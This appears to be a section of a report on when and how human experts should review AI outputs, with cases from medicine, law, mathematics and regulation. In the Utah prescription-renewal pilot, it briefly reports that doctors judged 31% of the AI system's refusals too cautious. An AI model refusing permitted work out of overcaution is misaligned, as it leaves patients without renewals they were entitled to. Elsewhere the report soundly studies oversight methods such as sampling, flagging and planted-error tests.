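Experts learn to recognise wrong answers largely by working through cases and finding out how they ended. Reviewing a model's answers gives them less of this practice. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that describes loss of skill as a long-term risk, because relying on AI gradually reduces opportunities to practise diagnostic reasoning.

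A junior doctor might once have worked out 1,000 diagnoses a year. If a model that is right 95% of the time now drafts them, about 50 will contain an error. A doctor who catches half of these gets 25 corrections to learn from, and may learn something false from the other 25. An experienced colleague can draw on skills learned before the model arrived, but the junior doctor may never acquire them.

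The decline would be hard to notice because results stay good as long as the model is right. It would show when the model failed on an unusual case and the reviewer could no longer recognize the error.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals test clinicians' unaided performance and track how often they override the AI, but says both measures still need evaluation. Override rates alone are ambiguous because a low rate can mean an excellent model or an inattentive reviewer. Planting a few known errors in a test set would help tell the two apart.

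Deciding before seeing the model's advice may also help reviewers keep their skills, because they still have to work out each case. This takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save, so an organisation might require it for only a sample of cases. Nobody yet knows how large that sample would need to be to keep experts in practice or to train new ones.

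## Deciding which tasks need an expert and at what point

Experts are expensive, and their review can make results worse as well as better, so an organisation has to choose which of a model's tasks get an expert. Five questions, asked in this order, help with the choice:

1. Can a machine check the answer?
2. Does the answer turn on facts that aren't in the prompt?
3. What does an error cost, and can anyone undo it?
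4. Does the available expert make the results more accurate?
5. Who has to answer for the result?

Running machine checks first saves the expert's time for questions no program can settle. People are also bad at some checks that programs do well. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and conservatively put the number of invented ones in 2025 at 146,932. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, even though experts review journal papers. The NASA scientists who checked a model's answers about their own papers also mostly overlooked false references.

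A missing fact requires an expert only when nobody else would know to ask for it, or when the knowledge is tacit. Otherwise, the patient can often supply it, or a program can fetch the record.

The harm an error does depends heavily on whether someone can still correct it. A mistake in an internal summary may take ten minutes to fix the next morning, while one that lets an appeal deadline pass may lose the case for good. Waiting for an expert can also do harm, for example when a patient runs out of medicine before a doctor gets to the request.

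Review raises accuracy only if the expert changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and a job title does not guarantee this. An organisation can check by giving its expert a batch of outputs for which the correct answers are known, including some planted errors. An expert who does badly may still be useful earlier in the process, for instance by writing test questions.

A law or professional code may require a particular person to answer for the result, whether or not that person improves it. As a compromise, that person could sign every decision but change the model's answer only when they can write down a reason.

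### When the expert should act

An expert can act at five points, and each of them leaves different errors in place:

| When the expert acts | Best use | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Preventing errors that would recur | Cases nobody thought to test, and later changes to the model |
| On every output | Few outputs and costly errors | Errors a tired or trusting reviewer accepts |
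| On a random sample | Measuring how often the system is wrong | Nearly all individual errors |
| On flagged cases | Finding the most errors per hour | Errors that look normal |
| After outcomes are known | Finding patterns across many cases | Harm that has already happened |

A test before release can prevent an error that would otherwise occur thousands of times. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends fixed sets of questions that developers rerun after every change. This matters because the model's supplier can release a version that behaves differently, even if the product built on it stays the same. The framework draws on earlier literature and one case study, an assistant inside clinical research software. It is a useful plan for testing, but Zhou doesn't measure how many errors such tests prevent.

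Reviewing every output works only while the reviewers can keep up. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is the number of outputs in a period, $L$ is the time a proper review of one output takes, and $C$ is the reviewers' total time. If the load $V \times L$ grows by 30% a year and an organisation doubles its reviewers once, it gains $\ln 2 / \ln 1.3$, or about 2.6 years. Even a permanent cut of 95% in the load would gain only 11.4 years.

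The 30% is an assumption, and Naito presents the whole model as theory. As some evidence of what happens when the condition fails, Naito cites research showing that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less often valid. The argument applies to courts, journals and patent offices, where anyone can submit as much as they like, but not to a hospital whose own caseload sets the number of diagnoses.

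Naito proposes limiting intake by features that a clerk could count, such as pages and references. Under assumed growth rates, this postpones the overload by a median of three years. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv introduced a simpler limit of two papers a month per submitter. Submissions still reached a record that month, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026), though one month is too short to judge the rule.

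### What 200 reviews can find

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error. An organisation's expert can review only 200 of them and catches 60% of the errors in the outputs they review. A random 200 will contain about 10 errors, so the expert will find about 6. If a program or a set of rules flags 200 suspicious outputs that contain 35 of the errors, the expert will find about 21.

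The difference matters even more if the expert also spoils some right answers. The last column assumes a rate of 5%:

| Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 10 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 200 flagged | 35 | 21 | 8.3 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 47.5 |

With this expert, reviewing all the outputs or a random sample of them does more harm than reviewing none, but reviewing the flagged outputs removes about 13 more errors than it adds.

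Flags also change how costly an error has to be before review is worth paying for. If a review costs $r$, an output has a chance $p$ of being wrong, and the expert catches a share $d$ of errors and spoils nothing, review pays when the cost of an error, $c$, satisfies

$$c > \frac{r}{p\,d}$$

If a review costs 20 dollars, checking a random output is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about 670 dollars. The threshold is about 190 dollars for a flagged output and nearly 1,800 dollars for one of the 800 unflagged outputs.

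Random review instead serves to estimate the error rate. If an expert finds six errors in 200 randomly chosen outputs, the estimated rate is 3%. An organisation that knows its expert catches only 60% of errors can correct this to 5%. Flagged cases can't provide this estimate because they aren't typical, and they don't include the 15 errors that weren't flagged.

A mixed plan serves both purposes. If the expert reviews 160 flagged outputs and 40 random unflagged ones, they catch only about four fewer of the flagged errors. The 40 unflagged reviews will find no errors in about 64% of batches, so the organisation has to combine results from many batches before it can judge how well the flags work.

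Many systems could flag an output when repeated runs disagree or when required information is missing. Comparing runs can miss systematic errors, because these tend to recur in each run. An expert in the field can write rules that catch some of these errors, such as one that sends every case with a rare drug combination to a pharmacist.

### A proof checked in Lean

Mathematics shows how far a machine check can go. Since Lean has checked every step of the Riemann proof, no expert has to read it to know that the reasoning holds. A specialist still has to confirm that the theorem at the end is the one people meant. One way to state it is

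$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

where $\zeta$ is the function whose zeros the hypothesis is about. A reader who knows the subject can compare this line with a textbook in minutes. The negative even numbers have to be there, because $\zeta$ is zero at each of them and the statement would otherwise be false. The number 1 is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.

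A mistake in the statement could make a correct proof worthless. If someone added the condition that the imaginary part of $s$ is below a billion, Lean would still accept a proof, but computers had settled that case long before 2026. The expert also has to read the definitions behind the symbols and the list of axioms, because a proof can rest on an assumption that someone added along the way.

A proof-checker cannot verify that a statement matches what its author meant, because the author's intent is a fact outside the prompt. Similarly, a program can pass all its tests and still not do what the customer wanted. The best time for an expert to check the statement is before the model starts work, because a mistake found afterwards wastes the whole run.

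### A court filing

Lawyers' mistakes with AI are unusually well documented because judges write about them. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 cases with invented material by 23 November 2026. The number of cases fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth quarter had 117 by that date. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. Recent quarters may also look low because some decisions take time to reach him.

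Charlotin describes *AI Hallucination Cases* as covering decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and it can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

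Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. An expert was responsible for those filings, yet the citations still reached the court.

A program can check whether the cited cases exist. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Someone still has to read each case carefully to see whether it supports the argument. Hicks adds that they need a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treated earlier ones, to find out whether a later court overturned the case. A lawyer who knows the client has to judge whether an argument gives away a point the client needed.

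In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising a brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. The cases were real, so checking only that they existed would have found nothing wrong.

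The lookup should run on every citation, since it takes almost no effort and doesn't make correct answers wrong. It can wrongly flag a genuine case that is missing from the database, so someone has to follow up each flag. The lawyer has to read the cases before filing, because afterwards the other side and the judge will have seen any mistake. The lawyer should read every case rather than a sample, since one false description can ruin an argument and a typical brief cites few enough cases to read them all.

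Citations also need the same check wherever they came from. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer denied using generative AI for that part of the brief and couldn't explain the citations. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court didn't settle how they got there. The court removed the citations, referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

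### A repeat prescription

Utah is testing how to reduce doctors' review in stages as a company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) combines nearly all the points at which an expert can review a task. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of decisions each month.

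At every stage, the system refers a request to a doctor if the information conflicts or the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor themselves. The system can't start a new treatment or renew controlled substances. Automated checks include matching the patient's name to the label on the bottle and looking up the latest prescription in a national database.

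A second stage makes it much more likely that doctors will see a dangerous renewal. Suppose one renewal in 250 is dangerous, each patient requests one renewal, and doctors recognise every dangerous one. There is still a 37% chance that the first 250 patients include no dangerous renewals. Over all 1,250 patients, that chance falls below 1%. Monthly sampling is much less likely to catch errors. If the system makes two dangerous errors in a month, a 5% sample has about a one in ten chance of including at least one of them, so once monthly sampling begins, safety depends mostly on the referrals.

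Early results were favourable, but they measured agreement, not safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97%. Counting approval from either doctor can only raise the figure, and the doctors worked with Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.

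The doctors' requests for more information suggest that some cases depended on facts the system hadn't collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether renewals should require access to the health record kept by the patient's own doctor. A reviewer who sees only what the AI collected can miss what it missed, so a better record may improve safety more than adding a second doctor would.

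Doctors also judged 31% of the system's refusals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but the system would also approve more unsuitable renewals unless it got better at distinguishing them from suitable ones.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It objected that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years", and that nobody had consulted the board before the launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal in the first phase. That addresses immediate danger better than outdated treatment, because a doctor who approves a renewal from a transcript hasn't examined the patient. But the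 agreement limits how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician.

Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal, so the published results don't yet show how the AI performs without them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits.

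In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots, for acne treatments, further prescription renewals and pelvic floor therapy care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health's acne pilot is the first in which AI writes an initial prescription. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that it also has three stages of review by doctors. A renewal builds on a doctor's earlier decision, whereas a first prescription needs a diagnosis, so results from the Doctronic pilot won't show whether the acne system is safe.

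### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so an organisation could comply by reviewing flagged cases if that is enough for the risk. Remote biometric identification is an exception, because two people must normally confirm a match separately.

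These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed by their use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis, whatever technology was used to prepare it. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the amount of checking an AI tool's output needs depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may therefore check a summary of familiar documents lightly, but *State v. Smith* does not allow this for citations.

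The law usually requires a licensed prescriber, which settles the fifth question for clinicians. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its requirements for Doctronic, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations.

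### When oversight protects the system instead of the public

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that this kind of responsibility can be unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares a human operator to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation. A doctor who has to approve 600 renewals in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, but the record will still show that a doctor approved any that go wrong.

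Elish's objection applies when the reviewer lacks the time or information to find the error, or has no real power to reject the output. It doesn't apply to the lawyers who filed invented cases, because nothing stopped them from looking the cases up. An organisation can check whether its reviewers have enough time by timing a proper review and comparing the result with the time they are given.

Another answer is to make the company liable as well. Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy against the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), goes further and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors that a rushed doctor would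 miss, but it doesn't guarantee that a harmed patient can prove what caused the harm, or that a small company can pay.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require, and that the policies let officials defend a flawed system by pointing to the human who supervises it. Before an agency puts an algorithm into use, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works.

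Green wrote about government algorithms before LLMs were in wide use, so his conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to a lawyer checking a brief. The experiments on automation bias partly support it in medicine, though doctors sometimes improved on poor advice. His demand for evidence is also practical. Doctronic's agreement sets benchmarks for how often doctors and the AI agree, but a doctor who approves everything would score perfectly on that measure. The state could test the review by mixing invented patients' unsafe requests with real ones and counting how many of the unsafe requests the doctors refuse.
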